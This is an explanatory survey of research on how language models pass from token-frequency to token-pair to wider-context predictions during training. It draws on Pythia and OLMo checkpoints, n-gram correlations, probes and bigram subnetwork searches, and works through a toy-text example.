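# The order in which language models learn features during training, from token pairs to wider context

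## What does it mean for a language model to learn things in an order?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. When training starts, the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, are random, so it gives every token about the same probability. By the end, its predictions draw on grammar, facts and text from much earlier in the document. The model learns these abilities at different times. Early in training, its predictions follow how common each token is. A little later they follow which token tends to come after which, and from there the model makes more and more use of wider context. Researchers study this order by saving copies of a model while it trains and then analyzing how the copies work internally.

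Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a trained language model is a snapshot of a process in time, and that a full explanation of its behaviour has to cover why training produced that behaviour. They object to studying only the finished model, as most research does. One regularity they think such an explanation could build on is that models learn the frequencies of single tokens first, then of pairs, then of triples.

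### Prediction, loss and training steps

The usual measure of a prediction is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a probability of 1/4 costs 2, and certainty costs nothing. The loss is the average surprisal over a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(token i | all tokens before it)

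Papers in the field mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In one training step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss on that batch. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. The text normally isn't sorted by difficulty, so common and rare words, and easy and hard sentences, arrive mixed together. Since the loss is the only training signal, any order in what the model learns has to come from the text, the network and the optimiser. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, labelled with the number of steps taken or tokens seen so far.

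Researchers describe what an early checkpoint has learned by comparing its predictions with those of much simpler models based on token counts. An n-gram model predicts the next token using only the n−1 tokens before it. A unigram model uses no context, only how common each token is. A bigram model uses the previous token, and a trigram model uses the previous two.

### A toy text and its loss levels

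A text that repeats "the cat sat the cat ran" without end has four distinct tokens, and we can calculate the exact loss for each way of predicting it.

| Prediction | What it uses | Loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | nothing | 2 |
| Unigram | how common each token is | 1.92 |
| Bigram | the current token | 0.33 |
| Trigram | the last two tokens | 0.33 |
| 4-gram | the last three tokens | 0 |

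The unigram figure comes from the word counts. "The" and "cat" each make up a third of the text and have a loss of 1.58 bits. "Sat" and "ran" each make up a sixth and have a loss of 2.58 bits. The average is 1.92 bits, barely better than guessing uniformly among the four words. Knowing the current token helps far more. "Cat" always follows "the", and "the" always follows a verb, so the loss falls to zero at two of every three positions. After "cat", "sat" and "ran" are equally likely, so the loss is 1 bit at every third position, or 0.33 bits on average. A second token of context adds nothing, because "the" always precedes "cat". A third token determines the verb, because "ran" always follows "sat the cat" and "sat" always follows "ran the cat".

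So each kind of knowledge sets a minimum loss. A model whose loss on this text is below 0.33 must be using more than token pairs. But a loss of exactly 0.33 doesn't show that a model uses only token pairs. A bigram predictor and a trigram predictor can both have that loss, and because they give the same probabilities at every position, no test of their output on this text could tell them apart.

Natural text has no such clear series of loss floors. A real model mixes many kinds of knowledge, and very different mixtures can reach the same loss, so studies in this field compare a model's probabilities with n-gram probabilities word by word instead of judging its progress from the loss curve. The floors also do not determine the order of learning, because the loss formula allows a model to go straight from 2 bits to 0 without stopping at 0.33. Experiments and theory are needed to establish whether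 real models stop there, and why.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. Many later papers adopt the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each position in the text, a matrix called the embedding turns the current token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a second matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

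Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues bring out what follows from this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which has an embedding W_E, an unembedding W_U and nothing between them. Its scores are

logits = W_U · W_E · (current token)

Such a model has access only to the current token, so it can at best approximate the table of bigram log-probabilities. On the toy text, its loss could approach 0.33 bits but never go lower. Adding MLPs without attention would not help, because their only input would also be the current token. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues find that in these models the path often supplies pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

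To get below 0.33, the toy model needs an attention head. At "cat", the head has to select the position two tokens back, where the last verb is, and write something into the residual stream that raises the score of the other verb. Elhage and colleagues show that every head uses separate matrices to determine where it reads and what it writes. Their detailed analysis covers only models with up to two layers and no MLPs, and they say that MLPs had proved much harder to understand.

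A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of its vectors. One example is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The vector points further along a certain direction in one case than in the other. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation, such as the verb-fetching just described. A token-pair circuit is one that raises the score of a next token given only the current token.

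### Pythia and OLMo

Studying the order of learning takes checkpoints, and most developers publish only final weights. Two open families supply the greater part of the evidence.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite to study how language models change during training. It has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), with 6 to 36 layers and residual streams 512 to 5,120 numbers wide. One copy of the suite was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and a second on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each copy, all sizes saw the same data in the same order. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the full 143,000 steps cover about 300 billion. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling to 512, then every 1,000 steps.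 Eleven of these checkpoints come from before step 1,000, in the first 1% of training, when much of the early development happens.

With only one training run per model size, an observed order could be an accident of the random starting weights or the shuffling of the data. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, therefore added 45 runs, using nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Development was highly consistent across seeds, but two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in their loss.

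The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) are larger and were trained on far more text. According to AI2's *OLMo* repository, the main training stage of OLMo 2 used 4 trillion tokens for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models and 5 trillion for the 13-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with every intermediate checkpoint and the training data.

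OLMo's public checkpoints show the very start of training in less detail than Pythia's. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) notes that the first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B comes after about 1 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that point near step 480. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses no Olmo 3 checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000. AI2 later reran the first 37,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B for people who study early training, but this release, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, also has a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps and is not an exact copy of the original run.

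Step counts also can't be compared directly between the families, because the number of tokens per step varies. By step 1,000, Pythia and OLMo 2 1B have trained on 2.1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B on 4.2 billion and OLMo 2 13B on 8.4 billion. How often a study samples checkpoints matters as much. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) takes a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens, which suits its aim of following training over as much as a trillion tokens. In Pythia, 20 billion tokens is about 9,500 steps, so a study with checkpoints that far apart can put later skills in order but cannot determine when a model first uses token pairs.

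### Three meanings of "learned first"

When a paper reports that a model learned one thing before another, it may be dating any of three events.

The first sense is a change in the model's output. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measure how closely a model's log-probabilities for words correlate with unigram, bigram and longer n-gram log-probabilities at each checkpoint. In this sense, a model has reached the bigram stage when its predictions most resemble bigram predictions, regardless of how it computes them.

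A second event is that some component starts to compute the thing being learned. Showing this requires interventions. If ablating a component (removing it or setting it to zero) destroys a behaviour, the component is necessary. If the component produces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled, it is sufficient. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, point out that a part that performs one sub-step of a task is necessary but not sufficient, while a redundant copy is sufficient but not necessary. They searched Pythia checkpoints for bigram subnetworks, which are small subsets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions on their own. In Pythia 1B, these subnetworks matched the bigram table best more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's output was most bigram-like.

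The third event is the appearance of a feature in the model's vectors, whether or not anything uses it yet. Researchers usually test for this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the feature off the vector. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses crosscoders, which find features automatically and follow each one across many checkpoints.

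In the toy text, a feature can be present without affecting the output. Suppose that at every "cat" the residual stream already points one way if the last verb was "sat" and the opposite way if it was "ran". The relative probabilities of the two verbs depend on the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. As long as that difference is at right angles to the feature's direction, each verb gets a probability of 1/2 and the loss stays at 0.33, even though the feature identifies the correct verb. If the rows then shift so that the correct verb leads by 2 logits, its probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.06, even if the layers below haven't changed.

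He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found the same kind of gap in real models. A token's logit is the product h · w of the final vector h and the token's unembedding row w, and training alters both. Between two checkpoints the logit changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

and the output alone cannot reveal which term was responsible. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 prefers the wrong verb, "is". When He and colleagues decoded the identical vector with the unembedding from the end of training, it favoured "are". Over the whole set of such sentences the swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. That gain is fragile, though: when they first rotated the final unembedding into the best match with the early one, accuracy dropped to 56.6%.

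Their probes provide stronger evidence. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear probe identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Control probes on the bare prompt tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, which suggests that the probe was not just learning the task itself or picking up clues in the wording. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result on eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and sorting. At every model size, probes recovered the right answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it.

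The dates therefore differ, and either can come first. With token pairs, the output looked most bigram-like well before the subnetwork reached its best, whereas with verb agreement, the feature was in place before the output reflected it. He and colleagues also changed when such a gap closed, by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. They compared what a probe could tell about the frequency class of the next token with what the model's own predictions expressed. The gap closed by step 1,024 at normal and four times normal speed, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of normal speed. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another, so models can differ in these early dates and still finish training with similar losses. They ran each setting only once, and the unembedding holds about 42% of all weights in models this small, compared with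 about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect at larger sizes is unknown.

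## Which statistics of text do models reproduce first?

Models' outputs are enough to show the progression from single words to pairs to longer runs. Researchers have found it in transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in several kinds of non-transformer networks.

### Comparing a checkpoint with word counts

The standard measurement is the correlation between a checkpoint's surprisals and those of n-gram models on the same test words. Researchers build the n-gram models by counting words and word sequences in the language model's training text. Each n gives one curve over training, and researchers use its peak to date the stage when the language model's surprisals correlate most strongly with that n-gram model's.

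Most long sequences never occur even in a huge corpus, so the longer n-gram models need a fallback. Michaelov and colleagues use a simple one:

p(w | last n−1 words) = count(last n−1 words, then w) / count(last n−1 words), if the sequence occurs

p(w | last n−1 words) = 0.4 · p(w | last n−2 words), if it does not

Correlation ignores scale. A model whose log-probabilities were all half as spread out as the unigram ones would still have a correlation of 1, although its predictions would be much flatter. Some studies therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and is zero only if they match exactly:

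KL = Σ p_ngram(w) · log₂ [ p_ngram(w) / p_model(w) ]

A harder problem is that the n-gram models overlap. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits a bigram log-probability into two parts:

log p(w | previous word) = log p(w) + PMI(w; previous word)

A word's bigram surprisal is its unigram surprisal minus its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the previous word. In the toy text "the cat sat the cat ran", "sat" has a unigram surprisal of 2.58 bits but only 1 bit after "cat", so its PMI there is 1.58 bits. Because bigram surprisal includes the unigram term, a model that has learned only word frequencies will already correlate with a bigram model. While the unigram correlation is still rising, a rising bigram correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning word pairs. It is much better evidence once the unigram correlation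 has started to fall.

### The first studies

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared how networks and children acquire words. They trained two transformers and two LSTMs (an older design that reads text one word at a time), and followed 611 words from a standard list of early child vocabulary through about 200 checkpoints. Each word's surprisal started at about 14.9 bits, the value for a random guess among some 30,000 tokens. Many words then moved towards their unigram surprisal, which is based only on how often the word occurs. "Lollipop" is so rare that its unigram surprisal is higher than that of a random guess, and the LSTM's surprisal for it rose towards that value before it fell.

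The KL divergences had the same order. All four networks came close to the unigram distribution and moved away from it, then did the same with the bigram distribution. Chang and Bergen argue that the movement away shows a real unigram stage, because it would not happen if unigram frequencies merely overlapped with correct predictions. This argument is not conclusive, because a network moving directly from random guesses to correct predictions could also pass somewhat nearer to the unigram distribution, since common words are likelier than rare ones in most contexts. The rare words are better evidence, because such a network would not be expected to get worse at predicting "lollipop". *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) later found the same levelling-off at unigram surprisal, so it fitted each learning curve with two successive drops instead of one.

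Nothing in the design of the two transformers favoured the adjacent word, since the vectors encoding word positions were random at the start of training. Chang and Bergen therefore suggest that the stages may come from the prediction task itself.

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested grammar instead of surprisal. Their test set, BLiMP, has 67 kinds of sentence pair in which only one sentence is acceptable, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". They measured each checkpoint's accuracy on each of the 67 kinds, then correlated these accuracies with those of simpler models. A small GPT-2 at first resembled a unigram model, but the resemblance faded quickly, and from some point on it resembled a bigram model more than any other n-gram model.

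Some of the network's scores also fell during training. A model can do well on one set of pairs by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself", a rule it can learn from word counts. The network did well on these pairs early and badly later, as expected if it first used this rule and then stopped.

Choshen and colleagues also trained a version of the network that averaged over all the preceding words and ignored their order. Early in training, the normal network resembled this version more than it resembled any n-gram model. Networks may therefore use which words have occurred nearby before they use word order, rather than simply progressing from one word to two to three. But the order-blind version was itself a neural network, and some of the resemblance may be due to that, since neural networks in the same experiments resembled one another far more than they resembled 5-gram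 models of equal accuracy.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the surprisal comparison to 5-grams. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times, saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured surprisal on a million tokens in context. The unigram correlation peaked around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens, followed by the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram correlations in that order. The runs agreed with one another most closely at almost exactly the unigram peak. Their agreement was lowest near the 5-gram peak, then rose until the end of training.

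When the checkpoints generated text, 99.8% of the output tokens at step 100 were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". A pure unigram model cannot favour one phrase like that, because it draws each word independently. Yet the unigram correlation peaked at about step 1,000, so a model may already be using context when word frequency best fits its predictions.

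### The same peaks in three architectures

All these networks were small, and each study used its own test. Michaelov and colleagues applied one test to 1,418 checkpoints from five sets of models.

| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Training runs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 per size up to 410 million, 1 per size above | The Pile |
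| Open-GPT2 | transformer | 117 and 345 million | 4 per size | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | transformer | 160 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | state-space model | 130 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-RWKV | recurrent network | 169 million | 6 | OpenWebText |

They trained the three Parc sets themselves for 4,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens), giving all three architectures the same text in the same order. The test words came from web sentences that occur in neither training corpus, so a model could not have memorised the sentences whole. The correlations were calculated from 77,999 such words.

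In every set, the correlation with n-grams peaked first for n = 1, then for each larger n in turn up to n = 5. As the correlation with each longer n-gram rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, so the models were moving away from the simpler statistics as well as adding to them. The log-probabilities were also similar across the three Parc architectures. From step 80 on, those of any two runs at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the runs shared an architecture.

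Size had more effect on the models' predictions at the end of training. Small models were then about as close to the longer n-grams as large ones were, but the large models had moved much further from the short n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to replace the simpler predictions.

The timing of the stages is less consistent than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier, but the larger Open-GPT2 model went through them later. The Pythia timings are also approximate, because each checkpoint in this analysis had about twice as much training as the one before.

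The team also tested whether models favour words that are close in meaning to their context. They represented each word by a ready-made vector, in which words with similar uses point in similar directions, and measured the angle between the target word's vector and the average vector of the preceding words. The raw correlations depended heavily on the choice of vectors. With one set, the effect peaked at the same time as the effect of word frequency, and with another it peaked near the trigram stage. The first set was strongly correlated with frequency (0.67 to 0.69, against 0.34 to 0.35 for the second), so much of its apparent effect of meaning could be due to frequency.

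To separate the influences, Michaelov and colleagues predicted each checkpoint's log-probabilities from unigram log-probability, 5-gram log-probability and similarity of meaning together. At first the weights on unigrams and meaning rose steeply, while the weight on 5-grams stayed flat or dipped below zero. Then the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose, after which all three changed slowly. With the n-gram terms held fixed, similarity of meaning mattered from early in training onward, and the results were mostly the same for both sets of vectors.

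At the unigram peak, these three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This is the best evidence that the unigram stage is more than a slight preference for common words. The share later fell, but never below half, even in the 12-billion-parameter model. The unigram weight also stayed above zero through the end of training, so trained models give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts imply.

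The Mamba and RWKV models were small and saw little text, and nobody has published the same n-gram comparison for the largest current models. Evidence of a different kind reaches somewhat further. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs on Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, with modern architectures of up to 6 billion parameters. They followed the loss on individual tokens in context and found that it usually stays level, drops within a short interval and levels off again:

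loss at step t ≈ final level + drop · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, τ is the time of the drop and λ is its steepness. Tokens that can be predicted from a short context tend to have an earlier τ than tokens that need a long one. The smooth n-gram curves are averages over many such drops. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* describes two drops rather than a single drop per token, but on a different time scale. In a run of 300 billion tokens, the unigram plateau would probably end almost immediately.

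N-gram counts can predict when a model learns particular facts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) calculated from the training text how strongly unigram, bigram and trigram statistics favour the right answer to a factual prompt. These figures can be computed before training starts, and they predicted when Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters would learn each fact. In the two smaller models, the best prediction relied on coarse statistics early in training and finer ones later. By the end, the trigram figure had 2.7 to 4.9 times the weight of the unigram figure.

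### Scoring models on scrambled text

A second test, borrowed from image recognition, changes the text instead of comparing predictions. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one network on real photographs in ten categories and others on imitations. The crudest imitations preserved only each category's average pixel values and how pairs of pixels vary together. Tested on real photographs, the network trained on these crude images performed as well as the normal one for about the first 50 training steps. Networks trained on more faithful imitations did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So for its first 50 steps, the normal network had gained nothing measurable from the finer structure of its photographs.

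Refinetti and colleagues conjectured that networks trained to classify use simple statistics of their data first and more complex ones later. They named this the distributional simplicity bias.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, turned the experiment round, training on real data and testing on imitations, and extended it to text. The extension needs a link between pixels and words. If each token is written as a row of zeros with a single 1, then the average of

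(1 if token 1 is "pear", else 0) × (1 if token 3 is "apple", else 0)

over many texts is exactly the probability that "pear" comes first and "apple" third. Averages of single entries thus give word frequencies, and averages of products of two entries give the frequencies of pairs. These are the counterparts of average pixels and of pixels that vary together. Strictly, the proof covers pairs with gaps between them, as in this example, but the experiments used only adjacent words.

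Belrose and colleagues generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from n-gram models and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on them. Unigram text has the right word frequencies but in random order. Bigram text has plausible adjacent pairs but makes no sense as a whole.

The loss on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The low point for unigram text came first. The random seed made very little difference. On 3-gram and 4-gram text the loss never rose, though on 3-gram text it levelled off at about the time the unigram and bigram losses were rising.

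The toy text shows why it is informative when loss falls on the original text and rises on bigram text made from it. In the original, "sat" and "ran" alternate after "cat", whereas in the bigram text they follow it at random. A model that uses only pairs has a loss of 0.33 bits on both texts. Suppose training teaches it to look back to the last verb and give the other one a probability of 0.88. Its loss on the original text drops to 0.06 bits. On the bigram text its loss rises to 0.54 bits, because the verbs no longer alternate and its prediction is correct only half the time.

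The fall in loss on scrambled text therefore shows that the model has learned the simple statistic, and the later rise shows that it has begun to rely on something else. A correlation can decline for other reasons, such as a general change in the model's confidence, but these are less likely to explain why loss rises on scrambled text while it steadily falls on real text.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall in loss to in-context learning rather than a return to word pairs. In-context learning means that the model adapts its predictions to the text it has been given so far. Early in training, Pythia 12B had the same loss at every position in a scrambled sequence. Later in training, its loss was lower at later positions, and on bigram text this pattern appeared only after step 8,000. This timing matches the second fall, but the evidence is correlational, because nobody disabled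 in-context learning to see whether the fall would disappear.

In the image experiments, the team also altered the simple statistics. They gave pictures from one category the pixel averages and covariances of another, and at its peak one network assigned over 40% of the altered pictures to the new category, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. They did not run an equivalent test on text, so the language-model results show only that early checkpoints manage well without the higher-order structure. The image experiments also showed that changing the simple statistics can change how a network classifies a picture.

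The two tests show the same order of stages, but their timing differs whether training is measured in tokens or steps. Pythia's low points on scrambled text came after 134 to 537 million tokens, while Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 was closest to word frequencies after 33 million. Measured in steps, Pythia was earlier, at no more than 256 steps compared with 1,000 for GPT-2.

### What the outputs leave open

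None of these experiments can establish that an early network contains a table of word pairs and that later training builds further machinery on top of it. The Parc models show why most clearly. A transformer brings in earlier words through attention heads, whereas Mamba and RWKV carry them forward in a running state that they update at every word, but the models' outputs were almost interchangeable from step 80 on. Since such different mechanisms can produce nearly the same bigram-like predictions, we can't tell from the predictions which mechanism a network uses.

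Even a single transformer could match bigram statistics in several ways. One set of weights might store pair frequencies and do nothing else. Many components might instead each contribute a little to the right score while also doing other work, so that no part of the network is specifically the bigram part. An average over thousands of words could also look bigram-like if the model used no context for some words and several words of context for others.

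A model may still contain a working bigram mechanism after its predictions move away from bigram probabilities, because later layers can outweigh what an earlier layer adds to the residual stream without removing it. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetworks matched bigram probabilities most closely long after the full model's predictions had moved away from them, which suggests that this does happen.

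## Where does a model store token pairs, and when?

The weights behind bigram predictions are easiest to find in the zero-layer transformer of Elhage and colleagues. Multiplying its embedding and unembedding matrices gives one score for every ordered pair of tokens, so the whole model is a table of token pairs.

### A table folded into two matrices

Two numbers per token in each matrix are enough to store the pairs in the toy text "the cat sat the cat ran". Each vector is then an arrow in a plane. In the unembedding, "cat" can point to 0°, "sat" and "ran" to 120°, and "the" to 240°. In the embedding, each token points in the direction of whatever follows it, so "the" points to 0°, "cat" to 120°, and both verbs to 240°. A pair's score is the dot product of the two arrows, which is highest when they point the same way. "Cat" therefore scores highest after "the", and the two verbs tie after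 "cat". As the arrows get longer, the loss approaches the bigram minimum of 0.33 bits.

With a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. At a width of 512, the narrowest in the original Pythia suite, the two matrices together hold about 51 million numbers. The model can't set each entry separately, so pairs have to share numbers, and some entries come out wrong.

Adding one layer of attention heads, without MLPs, adds a second kind of table. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the model's matrices and get a sum:

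scores = W_U · W_E · (current token) + Σ attention · W_U · W_OV · W_E · (earlier token)

The sum runs over all heads and all the positions they can read, and W_OV is the matrix that determines what a head writes. How much attention an earlier token gets depends on that token and the current one, so each head term links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any number of words can lie between the first two. For example, "Israel … K" raises the score of "nes", as in "Knesset". In the toy text, the useful skip-trigram is "sat … cat", followed by "ran". The head must also favor nearby positions, since both verbs occur further back.

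A head uses separate matrices for reading and writing, which causes a particular kind of error. If a single head raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Even in this small model, some of the information about token pairs is stored outside the first term of the sum. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens, and they attended only to tokens that could plausibly come next. Their attention therefore depended on information about which tokens tend to follow which. A head that attends to the current token also adds directly to the pair scores.

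In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) compared a model's table of token pairs with its training text. They trained a one-layer transformer with MLPs and 2.9 million weights on about 98 million tokens of English and code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the table has 16.8 million entries, computed from only 2.1 million numbers.

The largest entry in the row for "IN" belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training text. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, a by-product of squeezing many pairs into few dimensions. To find out which entries matter, they estimated how much each one changes the model's output:

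effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s · p(1 − p)]

Here w is the entry, s is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to the next token in question. An entry of 3 for a token with a probability of 0.0001 counts for less than an entry of 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.3. By this measure, "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the top entries in its row. The top two were "T" and "E", which do follow "IN".

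The model uses the second of these pairs to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model still predicts the final "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. So in a one-layer model, the largest weights can be a misleading guide to which pairs the model uses, and several components can jointly produce a single prediction.

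### Searching for a bigram subnetwork

Multiplying out the matrices works poorly in deeper models, because MLPs are not linear and the number of paths grows rapidly. Chang and Bergen instead search for bigram subnetworks, which are small sets of weights that make bigram predictions on their own.

They freeze the trained model and attach an adjustable number m to each weight. This number determines a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight:

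mask value = σ(m / T)

Every m starts at zero, where the S-shaped curve σ equals 0.5. The temperature T falls by a factor of 1.001 at each step, which makes the curve steeper and pushes the mask values apart. After 5,000 steps, an m that would have given 0.505 at the start gives 0.95. By the end, almost every mask value is close to 0 or 1, and Chang and Bergen round each one to 0, which drops the weight, or 1, which keeps it.

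The search adjusts the m values to lower this loss:

loss = −Σ p_bigram(w | current token) · log p_masked(w) + λ · (average mask value)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens w. It is lowest when the masked model's probabilities equal the bigram probabilities. The second term increases with the number of weights kept. With λ = 100, keeping 1% of the weights adds 1 to the loss, and keeping 0.17% adds 0.17. With λ = 0, the second term is zero, and the search keeps about half of the weights, since most of them have little effect whether they are kept or removed.

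Chang and Bergen ran the search on GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about a billion parameters, with λ from 0 to 1,000. They scored each subnetwork by the correlation r between its surprisals and a bigram model's. They then looked more closely at the smallest subnetworks whose correlation was still near the highest.

| Model | Weights kept | Share of maskable weights | Subnetwork's r | Full model's r |
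|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |

The correlation improved as more weights were allowed, up to about 10 million, and then levelled off. This number was roughly the same at every model size, although 10 million is 12% of the maskable weights in Pythia 160M and only 1.2% in Pythia 1B. A fixed number is plausible because the bigram table doesn't grow with the model.

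The mask doesn't apply to the embedding, the unembedding or the weights that normalise each layer's input, so these are always switched on. In Pythia 1B, the embedding and unembedding matrices contain about 200 million weights. The 0.17% excludes them and counts only the weights that the search added between the two matrices.

Text from the Pythia 1B subnetwork reads like text from a bigram model. One sample includes "The first time to be a few days", in which each word plausibly follows the one before, but the phrase as a whole makes no sense.

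### The first MLP and the turn towards the next token

The first layer's MLP holds the largest share of each subnetwork, and in Pythia 1B it does so at every checkpoint that Chang and Bergen examined. By the end of training, the MLPs of all layers together hold 82.1% of the subnetwork and attention layers hold 17.9%. Most of the attention weights in the subnetwork are in the matrices that determine what a head writes rather than where it reads, as one would expect when a prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens.

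The arrows from the toy text show what the first layer might contribute. Suppose a model uses the same arrows in both matrices, with "cat" at 0°, the two verbs at 120° and "the" at 240°. Without a layer between the matrices, "cat" would predict "cat" and "the" would predict "the". If a layer turned every arrow by 120°, "the" would predict "cat", "cat" would predict the two verbs, and the verbs would predict "the".

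Chang and Bergen looked for a turn of this kind in real models. They recorded the residual stream after each layer for 128,000 tokens and fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to the final layer's. Such a map can turn different directions by different amounts, and an eigenvalue a + bi corresponds to a turn of arctan(b/a). They used the median turn to measure how far a layer's vectors still are from next-token form. They also fitted a map from each layer back to the embeddings, to measure how far the vectors have moved from current-token form.

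In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median turn to the output from 70.5° to 46.3°, while the turn back to the input grew from 0° to 56.2°. No other layer produced such a sharp change. The bigram subnetworks showed the same change. In Pythia 160M, the bigram subnetwork alone reduced the turn to the output from 68.5° to 34.5°. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model produced a much smaller change. The effect was weaker in Pythia 1B's bigram subnetwork.

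The measurements on the full models do not depend on the mask search, so they are stronger evidence for the first layer's role than the subnetworks' position is. The search favours the first MLP even at step 0, when the model's weights are still random. Chang and Bergen suggest that earlier layers may receive larger gradients (the signals used to adjust parameters) during both model and mask training. Part of the subnetworks' concentration in the first MLP could therefore come from the search itself.

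### Does the search find a circuit or build one?

A network with hundreds of millions of weights has so many subsets that some might imitate a bigram model by chance. Chang and Bergen tested this by replacing parts of the trained model with random weights. For this test, they set λ = 0 to get the highest possible correlation. In the table, "Embeddings" means the embedding and unembedding together.

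| Network | r, Pythia 160M | r, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, best mask | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Random layers with trained embeddings, best mask | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Entirely random model, best mask | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Trained embeddings with nothing between them | 0.305 | 0.628 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 |

In the second row, where the embeddings were trained, the search did just as well with random layers as with trained ones. Much of the knowledge of token pairs must therefore be in the embeddings, which makes it harder to claim that training stores the bigram table in the layers.

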